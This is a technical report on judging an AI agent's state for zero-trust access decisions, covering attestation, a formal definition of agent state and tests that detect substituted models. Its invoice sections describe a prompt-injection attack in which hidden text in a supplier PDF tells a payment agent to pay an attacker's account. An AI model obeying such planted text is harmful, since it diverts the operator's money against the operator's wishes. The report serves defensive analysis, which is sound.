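# Determining the current state of an AI agent for trust decisions: model weights, conversation history, tool calls and intermediate outputs

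## What do access systems check about devices and users, and how does an AI agent work?

Access control determines which requests for data or services a computer system allows. For most of its history, it dealt with people and the machines they use. Many organisations now check both at the moment of a request, including who has signed in and whether the laptop has its patches and an encrypted disk. Security engineers call the condition of a device or user account its posture, and they have had years to work out what it should include. AI agents now make requests too. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that feeds it text, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results. Because an agent can read a mailbox, change a database or send a payment, the owner of the mailbox or database has good reason to check the agent's condition before granting access,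 but posture has no direct equivalent for agents.

### Zero trust

Under the older model of corporate security, companies guarded the edge of the network with firewalls. A machine inside could reach most internal services with little further checking. Ward and Beyer (2014) pointed out in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who gets past the perimeter therefore has fairly easy access to everything behind it. Phones and cloud services worsened the problem by leaving companies with no clear perimeter to guard.

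*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as SP 800-207, defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate decisions on each request while treating the network as already compromised. A request from inside the office network gets no extra trust. The system judges each request on current evidence, grants only the access the task needs, and keeps checking throughout the session. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. The framework covers "subjects", a term that includes applications and other non-human requesters, so in principle it covers AI agents, but the evidence it lists describes computers and accounts.

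A policy system has two components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point sits in the path between requester and resource, where it opens, monitors and closes the connection. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by instructing the enforcement point. They advise putting enforcement as close to the resource as possible, so that few things share the trusted zone behind it. They compare the enforcement point to an airport checkpoint. Everyone in the boarding area past the checkpoint has the same standing, and the checkpoint can't apply any further rules to them.

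Some policy engines apply fixed criteria and refuse a request that fails any of them. Others compute a confidence score from weighted inputs and compare it with a threshold for the resource, which allows a middle outcome, such as permission to read a file but not to change it. Engines also differ in whether they use past requests. An engine that evaluates each request alone is fast, but it can miss an attacker who stays within a stolen account's normal permissions. One that keeps a history can detect, in Rose and colleagues' example, that a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day has opened more than 100.

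### What goes into posture

BeyondCorp, Google's own zero trust system, bases access decisions mostly on data about devices. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Some of the data were observations, such as the installed software or the result of the last security scan. Staff entered the rest by hand, including the name of a laptop's owner. A component called the Trust Inferer used dozens of these fields to assign each device a trust tier, and every internal service had a minimum tier. A laptop missing some non-critical patches might drop to a middle tier and lose access to a few applications. One with a reported infection might reach only the services needed to repair it, and a stolen one could not reach any.

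Google kept a device's identity separate from its level of trust. Each device carries a certificate, a cryptographic credential that only identifies the device. An earlier design issued certificates only to trusted devices, so a device certified once a year might go a year without being re-evaluated (Google, 2019). In the later design, a separate system re-evaluates a device's trust tier whenever data about the device change. Basic access requires an approved version of the operating system, and the highest tier also requires disk encryption and the latest security patches.

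Even so, the inventory could be wrong. Osborn and colleagues report typing errors, and repairs that moved parts between machines until one record described two laptops. Staff could fix these ordinary faults by inspecting the machine.

The table lists the fields needed for later comparisons, most of which appear in the two accounts above. NIST's draft practice guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) adds the consistency of a user's behaviour to the evidence available at the time of access.

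| Posture of | Field | What it tells the policy system |
|---|---|---|
| Device | System version and patch level | Whether flaws with a known repair are still open |
| Device | Disk encryption | Whether a thief could read the stored data |
| Device | Management status | Whether the organisation controls the machine and its management software is running |
| Device | Installed software, last security scan | Whether unapproved or malicious programs are present |
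| User | Account and role | Which resources the person's job calls for |
| User | Second factor | Whether the person has proved possession of something besides a password, such as a phone or security key |
| User | Location and time | Whether the request fits the person's usual pattern |
| User | Risk score | How far recent sign-ins and behaviour depart from normal |

Suppose a personnel officer opens the staff database from a company laptop. In the deployment Rose and colleagues describe for this case, the request proceeds as follows.

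1. Client software on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine checks the user and the device. Google's *Mobility best practice in connected workspaces* puts the user first: only after verifying the person does the system compare the device's risk profile with the tier that the service requires.
3. Suppose the officer has used a second factor, the role permits access to staff records, and the laptop has an encrypted disk and current patches. The engine approves and logs the decision.
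4. The administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database, supplying details such as a session key. Encrypted data begin to flow.
5. The channel closes when the work is done, or earlier if the session times out or a security alert arrives.

Every check in the second step compares a recorded value with a rule, so the engine doesn't have to determine what the officer intends to do with the records.

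### Attestation

Much of the device data comes from software on the device itself, and malware that controls the operating system could make that software falsely report that the device is healthy. Attestation addresses this problem by providing signed evidence of what is running on a machine, which another party can check. On laptops and servers, it usually begins with measured boot.

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory loads a small program called the bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In measured boot each stage computes a hash of the next one before starting it. A hash is a short string of fixed length computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different string. The hashes go into the registers of a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers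 while the machine runs. It can only extend them, an operation in which the chip computes

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. As Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes, the final value therefore depends on the exact sequence of components that the machine loaded. An altered bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel, but by then the read-only code has already recorded the hash of the altered bootloader, and no later step can take it back out. On request the chip signs the register values with a key that it holds. The verifying party compares them with the values for approved software.

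*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334, supplies the standard names for the parties. The attester produces the evidence. The verifier checks it against approved "reference values", which typically come from the manufacturer, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide what to allow. In the example above, the laptop is the attester, an attestation service is the verifier and the policy system is the relying party. The laptop can fetch its result in advance and present it like a passport, or the relying party can forward the evidence to the verifier, as an employer runs a background check. Either way, someone must approve the reference values beforehand. If a hash matches none of them, the verifier can tell that the software is unfamiliar, but not whether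 it is harmful.

A signature alone does not show when the chip made it, so an attacker could record the evidence from a healthy machine and present it again later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable single-use number, and the chip includes it in what it signs. Sokolov tried the procedure on an emulated chip. Old evidence replayed against a new nonce failed the freshness check. When Sokolov changed the register value that stood for an AI model's file, the signature remained valid but the comparison with the approved value failed. The test used no real chip or model, so it supports the design of the protocol but provides little evidence about the security of any actual machine.

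A nonce shows only that the signing took place after the verifier generated the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed values may be much older, for example measurements the machine stored when it started, and that the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

Measured boot covers a whole machine from the bottom up. A trusted execution environment is hardware that does something similar for one program or virtual machine. It isolates the program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and its administrators, and hashes the program as it loads. A customer can then check which code is running on somebody else's computer. This assurance depends on the hardware maker and on the isolation withstanding attack. The hash does not cover the data the program processes after loading, which make up much of an agent's state.

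### How an agent works

NIST has begun to extend this framework to agents. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that a NIST concept paper on agent identity and access lists SP 800-207 among the guidance that could inform the project. Slides from the *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), held by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), mention over 500 responses to a request for information on agent security. The responses are meant to inform a set of security controls for agent systems, which was still in development in May 2026.

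At the centre of an agent is a language model, which works on tokens: words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has fixed and that determine how it turns input into output. Its input at a given step is the context, the exact sequence of tokens that it receives. From the context and the weights the model computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its activations, and finally one score for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling turns the scores into a choice. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability in the usual method is

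*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting. At a low temperature the highest-scoring token nearly always wins. At a higher one the others get more of a chance, and the same context can lead to different outputs on different occasions. The serving software draws a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the output is complete. Random sampling has a consequence for auditors, which Sokolov draws: a third party cannot simply rerun the model on the recorded input and expect to get the recorded output.

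The weights ordinarily stay the same while the agent works, and they hold no record of the previous step. Anything the agent appears to remember is text that was put back into the context, usually by the harness. The harness is the program that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its memory.

For example, an agent might pay a company's suppliers. The company is the operator, the party that runs the harness. Another firm, the model provider, runs the model on its own computers. The bank is the resource owner, the party whose service the agent needs to access. One payment might go as follows.

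1. The harness assembles a context from the operator's instructions, the day's task and descriptions of the available tools, say one that reads email and one that sends payments. It sends this to the model provider.
2. The model's output is a tool call, a structured request that names the email tool and the message to open. The model has no access to the mailbox. The harness reads the request and fetches the message, using a credential that the operator has given it.
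3. The harness adds the text of the message, an invoice for €4,200, to the context and calls the model again.
4. The model produces a second tool call, this time naming the payment tool, the supplier's account number and the amount. The harness sends the request to the bank, and the bank's policy system allows or refuses it.
5. The bank's reply goes into the context as the result of the call. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer in place of another tool call.

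The division of labour varies a little, since some model providers run certain tools, such as web search, on their own computers.

Many models also write reasoning text, or chain of thought, before an answer or a tool call. In the fourth step, this text might compare the invoice with a purchase order. The model computes each new token from those before it, including the reasoning tokens, so the reasoning can change which account number or amount the model outputs.

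Text written by an outsider can also change what an agent does. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts on them against its operator's wishes. This works because instructions and data reach the model in the same sequence of tokens, and nothing reliably keeps them apart. For example, a line hidden in an invoice could substitute the attacker's account number. The bank would then receive a payment request from an approved model and an unaltered harness, running on a fully patched machine.

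## What counts as the state of an agent at a given moment?

A useful definition of an agent's state must include the line hidden in the altered invoice, which no check of the model, the harness or the machine would reveal. It should also exclude anything that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because otherwise a policy system would never finish collecting data.

The control theory definition of state works for AI agents. A system's state at a given moment is the least information needed to determine the probabilities of what it does next, given its future inputs. The definition refers to probabilities because sampling makes a model's output partly random. It takes future inputs as given because nothing in an agent today determines which emails will arrive tomorrow.

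*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives a small example of an agent whose memory has three possible values, α, β and γ. The agent outputs 0 at α and 1 at β or γ. Its environment holds a hidden bit. An output of 0 resets the bit at random, and an output of 1 leaves it unchanged. The agent then receives a noisy reading of the bit and computes its new memory value from the old value and the reading. Anyone who knows that the memory is at β can predict the next output with certainty, without knowing the hidden bit or how the agent reached β. The memory value is the agent's state, and the hidden bit is the environment's state.

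The same idea applies to language models. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), pairs of agents play a game in which each outputs one of two words and then receives the other's choice. An agent remembers at most its last *H* exchanges, and this memory fixes the probability that it outputs the first word. There are (4^(*H*+1) − 1)/3 possible memories, or 1,365 when *H* is 5, so a researcher could list every state the agent can be in.

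On this definition, an agent's history is part of its state only where it has left a trace. Suppose an agent reads a malicious document, and the harness later deletes the document from the context and everything the model wrote under its influence. The agent is then in the same state as if it had never read the document. Deletion this thorough is hard in practice. For example, a harness that summarises a long context to shorten it may carry the malicious instruction into the summary.

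### The definition written out

For an agent built on a language model, two lines describe a step of the loop:

*y*ₜ ~ p(*y* | *W*, *C*, *x*ₜ)

*x*ₜ₊₁ = h(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *M*ₜ)

In the first line, *y*ₜ is the model's output at step *t*, including any reasoning text and any tool call. It is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on the weights *W*, the serving configuration *C* and the context *x*ₜ. The harness then carries out the action, receives a result *o*ₜ and builds the next context. It may also update the stored memory *M*ₜ, which is whatever it keeps between steps outside the context, such as a file of notes. The letter h stands for the harness's program and settings.

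*W*, *C* and *x*ₜ determine the probabilities of the next output. Later outputs also depend on *M*ₜ and *h*, so the full state includes all five.

The weights ordinarily stay the same for the whole task. The serving configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes a hosted model's answers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list system prompts, filters, sampling settings, serving software, hardware and routing among its usual components, and note that providers assemble it for each request. Some components act after the model has computed an answer, as when a filter blocks it, so *y*ₜ here means the output that reaches the harness. A hidden prompt that the provider inserts could go under either *C* or *x*ₜ, since the model receives it in the same sequence as the rest of the context. It counts here as part of *C* because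 the provider controls it and the operator cannot see it.

*C* can change between two steps of one task. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The main reason it gives, quoted in Willison (2025), is that the number of requests the server processes together as a batch varies with load. Batch size affects how the arithmetic is rounded, and rounding can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. An operator cannot find out how many other requests shared a batch with its own, so treating batch size as extra randomness in p is more practical than treating it as a setting to record.

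Numerical precision is a setting that a provider can record. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared outputs in two 16-bit number formats, again always choosing the highest-scoring token, and found that they differed. Recomputing the final scores in 32-bit precision at steps with a near tie made the outputs agree on 22 more prompts out of 100. A provider can also change *C* on purpose while keeping the model's public name.

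The context changes at every step. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes the record of an interaction from the token sequence that the software produces by adding system prompts and tool descriptions to that record. In the usual design, the record only grows, and the model receives every earlier action and result again at each later round until the context is full.

With *W* and *C* fixed and no outside memory, the state changes only when the context does. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states according to its input. Each possible context is one state, and the machine moves to its next state by adding a new token to the end of the context and dropping the oldest one. There are far too many states to list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024),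 Meta's description of its downloadable models, gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the number of possible full contexts has about 670,000 digits.

Even when an agent's complete state is known, no general method can determine where its loop will end. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove this in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, using a contrived agent. The agent is instructed to simulate an arbitrary computer program and to delete the system's root directory only if that program halts. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent was safe would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. The result does not contradict the finite state machine description, because the simulation needs unlimited memory outside the context. It also applies only to a checker that must work for every possible agent, so it has little bearing on whether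 a particular agent will pay the wrong account within its next ten steps.

### Basic and derived state

While an agent runs, the provider's computer holds many numbers besides the weights and the context, most of them in the key-value cache. In each layer, the model computes a list of numbers called a key and another called a value for every token. To process a new token, it uses an operation called attention, which compares the token with the keys of earlier tokens and takes a weighted mixture of their values. The serving software stores the keys and values in this cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

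Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give the size of the cache per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where a head is one of several parallel attention units and the 2 covers key and value. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in Meta's paper, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes a number, that makes

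2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

For a context of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up about 17 GB, slightly more than the model's 8 billion weights at the same precision. The token sequence itself fits into about 280 kB, roughly one sixty-thousandth the size of the cache, because identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits.

Despite its size, the cache adds almost no information, because the software can recompute it from the weights and the context. This makes it derived state, as opposed to basic state such as the weights and the context. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six small models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with each model twice, once with the cache and once by processing the whole sequence again at every step, and the tokens were identical. They also tried a shortcut that rebuilds keys and values from one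 stored vector per token. It failed on a model where most layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, because rebuilding those keys also requires each token's position in the window. Full recomputation still gave the same 30 tokens on that model.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, dispute that cached and uncached computation are equivalent. The two methods add numbers in different orders, which affects the rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. In a controlled test on three models, the chosen token changed in 1.03 to 1.15% of cases in 16-bit arithmetic and never in 32-bit. In their larger experiment, all 31,500 pairs of runs diverged within 128 tokens, but rounding was probably not the only cause. The models solved at most 6.6% of the mathematics problems in that experiment, and the average gap between the cached and uncached probability distributions was roughly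 a hundred times the gap in the controlled test.

The controlled result is compatible with that of Qasim and colleagues, whose test was small. If about 1.1% of tokens change, 180 tokens will contain two changes on average, and none about one time in seven. The cache is therefore redundant apart from rounding differences, and an auditor who has the weights, the serving configuration and the context would learn very little more from a copy of it.

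This holds only if the cache came from the context. In another experiment, Qasim and colleagues gave a small model a question about the language of France and replaced its intermediate numbers with those from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra". If a fault or an intruder altered these numbers in memory, the context would likewise no longer explain the output.

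Reasoning text is basic state even though the model produced it, because sampling is random and a rerun can't reliably reproduce the same text. If the harness or the provider drops the text before the next step, it is no longer part of the state.

### Memory, sub-agents and other boundary cases

Under this definition, a doubtful item is part of the state if changing it, while keeping everything else and all future inputs the same, changes the probabilities of the agent's later actions. Applying this test requires deciding what counts as an input. This report treats a store as part of the agent if only the agent and its harness can write to it.

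Memory files pass the test. *MemWM* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, although its model predicts how an environment will respond rather than acting in that environment. The software extracts lasting facts from the interaction history and stores them. At each step, it forms a query from the current context and the proposed action, then retrieves a few relevant entries. Most entries therefore do not affect the next output, but any of them may affect a later one. A false note about a supplier's bank details could sit unused for weeks until the supplier sends another invoice. So all of *M*ₜ counts as state, including the entries that the harness has not retrieved.

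A shared workspace, such as a folder that colleagues and other agents can edit, is part of the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) distinguishes environments like web search, where the conversation history is the only state, from terminals and operating systems, which keep an internal state that changes with each action. Like a terminal, the folder keeps its own state, and its contents reach the agent as results *o*ₜ. An agent may leave notes for itself there, but someone else can edit them before it reads them back, so the harness should treat them as outside input.

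Agents can also hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which have their own contexts. Shi and colleagues distinguish hierarchies, where sub-agents return results to a coordinating agent, from joint arrangements, where agents share state as equals. In a hierarchy, the coordinator receives a sub-agent's answer much as it would receive a tool result, and a sub-agent that can only return text may count as part of the environment. But if the sub-agent can send payments with the same credential, the state that matters to the bank's decision includes the sub-agent's context too. In general, the agent's boundary should include every model that can act under the authority in question.

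An agent's state includes pending jobs that its harness holds, such as a payment due to be sent on Friday. The model's next output does not depend on the job unless the context mentions it, but the agent consists of the model and the harness together, and the harness will send the payment whatever the model writes in the meantime. A standing order that the bank already holds is part of the bank's state instead.

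Credentials that the harness holds are not part of the agent's state, because they do not affect the model's next output. If the operator exchanges the agent's bank credential for one with a higher payment limit, the model's next output has exactly the same probabilities as before, and only the bank's response to it changes. A policy system still needs a record of the credential, but as part of the agent's authority rather than its state. A password pasted into the context is part of the state, because the model can then copy it into an output.

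### Other definitions in the literature

Shi and colleagues describe an agent in terms of belief, intention and permission. Belief is the agent's picture of the outside world, built from the material in its context window, the stretch of text the model can process at once. Intention is the sequence of plans the agent generates to reach its goal. Plans remain provisional until the system authorises them, and permission limits what the system will authorise. Each tool result updates the belief, and the agent forms its next intention from the updated belief and the user's goal. Shi and colleagues then compute trust scores from these quantities.

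The vocabulary is useful for describing attacks. An invoice with false news that a supplier has changed banks corrupts the agent's belief, while one containing the instruction "pay this account first" acts on its intention. But belief and intention are derived state. They follow from *W*, *C* and *x*ₜ, and an observer has to infer them because they aren't stored in any file or register. The model of Shi and colleagues also treats the user's goal as constant throughout the task. In practice, the goal is a run of tokens in the context like any other text, and a planted instruction succeeds by competing with it.

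Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, use "context" in a wider sense than this report's *x*ₜ. They mean the "cumulative application-level state", which they distinguish from the context window. It includes conversation history, intermediate results and dependencies between workflow steps, such as a rule that the agent may use customer data only after a proof of anonymisation exists. Most of this corresponds to *M*ₜ and to the records from which the harness builds *x*ₜ. They also count credentials and session data as context when the application stores them there. This suits their aim of protecting the records from tampering, since an intruder could exploit a stolen credential as well as a forged message. They assume that the model provider is uncompromised and delivers unmodified outputs, so their scheme covers neither *W* nor *C*.

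In the general literature on agents, "state" often means something outside the agent. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) follows the convention of reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. Its states describe the environment as the agent can access it, such as the contents of a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent is a rule that turns states into probabilities of actions. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) defines an agent's memory as all the context items from all its sessions. This definition is closer to *x*ₜ and *M*ₜ, but it includes old items that no longer affect anything. A log of "agent state" could follow any of these conventions. If it follows the reinforcement learning convention, it may show the page an agent was viewing but omit the agent's instructions.

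### The invoice example

Suppose the €4,200 invoice in the earlier payment example is a PDF from a paper supplier whose real account number ends in 118. Someone with access to the supplier's mailbox has added an instruction to the PDF, in white type, to pay an account ending in 907 and disregard older records.

1. The context holds the operator's instructions, the day's task and descriptions of three tools, which open files, look up suppliers and send payments. The model outputs a call to open the PDF.
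2. The harness adds the text of the PDF to the context, including the planted line. The model outputs a call to look up the supplier.
3. The company's records return the account ending in 118. The model outputs a request to pay €4,200 to one of the two accounts, and the harness sends it to the bank.

The table shows the agent's state at step 1, before it reads the PDF, and at step 2, just after the text enters the context.

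| Part of the state | Before reading the PDF | After reading the PDF | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights *W* | The model as trained | Unchanged | Model provider |
| Serving configuration *C* | Precision, sampling settings, filters, hidden prompts, routing | Normally unchanged, apart from server load | Model provider |
| Context *x*ₜ | Instructions, task, three tool descriptions | The same, plus the call to open the file and the whole text of the PDF | Operator, who sends it to the provider |
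| Stored memory *M*ₜ | Notes on earlier invoices | Unchanged, unless the harness saves a note about new bank details | Operator |
| Harness program and settings h | Tool list, rules for building the context | Unchanged | Operator |
| Pending jobs | None | None | Operator |
| Key-value cache (derived) | Keys and values for the original context | The same, plus those for the added text | Model provider |

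At step 1 the attacker's account number is not in the state, so the chance that the agent will pay that account is practically nil unless a later input supplies the number. At step 2 the chance is higher. How much higher depends on *W* and *C*, since a provider may have trained the model to ignore such instructions or may run a filter that catches them. The lookup at step 3 adds the correct number to the context and may lower the chance again. A planted line of 40 tokens adds 85 bytes to the basic state and, in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, about 5 MB to the cache.

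The model provider, the operator and the resource owner can each observe part of this state. The provider has the weights, the serving configuration, the cache and the context it receives. It does not see stored memory that the harness leaves out of the context, or what the harness does with a tool call. The operator can record the context its harness sends, the outputs, the tool results, the stored memory and any pending jobs. With a hosted model, the operator can judge what is running only from the outputs, the provider's metadata and public documentation, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe for an outside verifier.

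The resource owner, here the bank, sees the least of the agent's state, yet it must decide whether €4,200 goes to the account ending in 907. It receives an account number, an amount and a credential, and it learns about the rest only if the operator or the provider supplies evidence. One organisation may fill two of these roles, though the bank fills only one. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers is both operator and provider, and the company in the example also owns the supplier records that its agent consults at step 2.

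## Can an outside party establish which model is running, and how it is served?

Suppose the bank in the invoice example keeps a list of models allowed to send payments, and a request arrives with a note that the agent runs on one of them. If the model is hosted, both the bank and the agent's operator must take the provider's word for this unless they can test the model from outside or the provider supplies evidence that others can check.

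### What the model's name refers to

A provider can change what runs behind a hosted model's name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company rolled it back within four days. The public name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that users could not tell which version they were using, and that researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. Regulators had a similar problem when reports emerged in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the fault.

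An entry on the bank's list has the same weakness. Somebody evaluated and approved a particular configuration, but the list records only a name. Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier stable if it leads to the same configuration in every case that matters, whatever the date, region or customer. If the name isn't stable, the bank can't tell whether it is dealing with the system the evaluators tested, even if their evaluation was accurate.

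OpenAI's documentation describes dated model names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as fixed snapshots. OpenAI has also returned a short string called system_fingerprint with each response, and documented it as identifying the configuration that served the request. To test how stable this string was, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt from one account each time, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

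| Model name | Kind of name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | General name | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | General name | 7.2% | 223 |

If a policy system had approved only the most common value for any of these names, it would have refused more than 80% of the requests, even though all of them were sent to the right model. The string is therefore not a stable reference, even for dated snapshots.

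The study does not show that the weights changed, because OpenAI has never published exactly what the string depends on, and a different type of server or a new software version might be enough to alter it. The values do seem to carry some information about the model. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot (94% of that snapshot's values), which fits OpenAI's documentation that the general name pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no values with any other name. So the string may help to tell one snapshot from another, but it can't show that a snapshot is still served as it was last month. OpenAI now marks the string as deprecated, and the newer Responses API does not return it.

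### Testing the model from outside

An outsider can also send a model questions and study the answers. The usual worry is that a company that resells access to many models, or hosts a model someone else trained, might bill for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. It might also run a quantised copy, in which the weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for Meta's Llama models, which found that the outputs at 11 of them were statistically incompatible with the original weights.

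That audit compared whole collections of answers from the endpoint and from a trusted copy. Bruckner's own test needs only one word per answer. It relies on the fact that language models are poor at choosing at random and that each has its own biases. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o mostly gave 42, 37 or 57 in Bruckner's sample, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks, including colours, cities and coin flips, in four languages, for 40 combinations of task and language. The distance between two models is the average difference between their answer distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no answer in common. On a single task, two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.075 apart, and answers from different models were typically 0.489 apart.

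To verify a claimed model, the auditor sets a maximum distance and rejects anything beyond it. With all 40 combinations, Bruckner could set this limit so that the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word queries, both rates rose to 10.6%. The census of 165 models cost $34.44, so an operator could afford to repeat the check every day. Acting on the result is harder, because if both error rates are 7.3% and one endpoint in a hundred is an impostor, only about one alarm in nine is correct.

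The test is also less reliable across hosts, because serving software and precision affect the answers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of companies that served the same model. In ten of those pairs, the two deployments' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner treats such gaps as statistical deviations with several innocent explanations, such as updated weights or openly declared quantisation. The census also excluded all models that must reason before answering, because a number chosen after hidden reasoning comes from a different process. This exclusion matters because many agents run on such models.

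A reseller may also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test for this called IRIS. The auditor asks for short random strings, such as eight digits, and software computes 179 statistics on each reply, including how often each symbol occurs and how long the runs are. A classifier trained on replies from known models then estimates the probability that the claimed model wrote the reply. If the reseller substitutes the model on every request, the auditor can soon detect it from the average of these estimates. If the reseller does so on only a fraction of them, genuine replies dominate the average, so IRIS instead counts replies that would be very unusual for the claimed model.

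The number of queries follows from a short calculation. Suppose a substitute's reply is recognisably unusual with probability *q*. The chance that *m* queries turn up no such reply is at most (1 − ε*q*)^*m*, and to bring it below δ the auditor needs about

*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

queries. If the reseller diverts one request in ten and half of the substitute's replies give it away, 60 queries will catch it 95% of the time. This assumes that the claimed model hardly ever produces such replies itself. If the two models resemble each other, the number of queries grows with 1/ε² instead, and halving the diverted share quadruples the cost of the audit.

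Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on replies from 17 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. They mixed the replies to imitate a reseller that diverts 30% of requests. With 80 queries, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time on average across 218 of the 272 possible pairs of claimed model and substitute. The other 54 pairs, many of them closely related models, were too hard to separate. IRIS raised a false alarm in 1.7% of honest cases. It did much better when a substitute answered every request, separating genuine from substituted service almost perfectly on six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues designed IRIS not to flag a change in temperature alone, because such a change earns a reseller nothing, but an operator might want to know that its payment agent now samples at a higher temperature.

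In a live trial, IRIS distinguished between the two providers in 14 of 15 pairs serving the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in quantisation and low-level software. For a bank, though, such a sensitive test isn't much help, because honest hosts also differ from one another.

The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that providers choose their own temperatures, add default system prompts and penalise repeated words, usually without documenting it. These choices shift all the answers from an endpoint together, whereas a substitute model that handles only some requests leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few that look odd.

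1. The auditor sends ordinary prompts and feeds each answer through its own copy of the claimed model. For every token, the software computes the surprisal *s*ₜ, which is minus the logarithm of the token's probability, together with its expected value *H*ₜ and variance σ²ₜ.
2. It gives each answer the score *z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σσ²ₜ. Answers that the claimed model really wrote should score around 0, and few should score above 3.
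3. It finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift caused by the provider's settings.
4. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the most permissive limit. For short answers from one of the models, that was 7 answers in 200.

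The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models. With a tenth of the answers replaced, the test used 200 requests and detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. This cost less than $0.16 in charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Mei and colleagues recalibrated two older tests to tolerate the same variation among honest endpoints, and on short answers neither detected substitution at this rate. Their test also reacts to some hidden prompts. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt.

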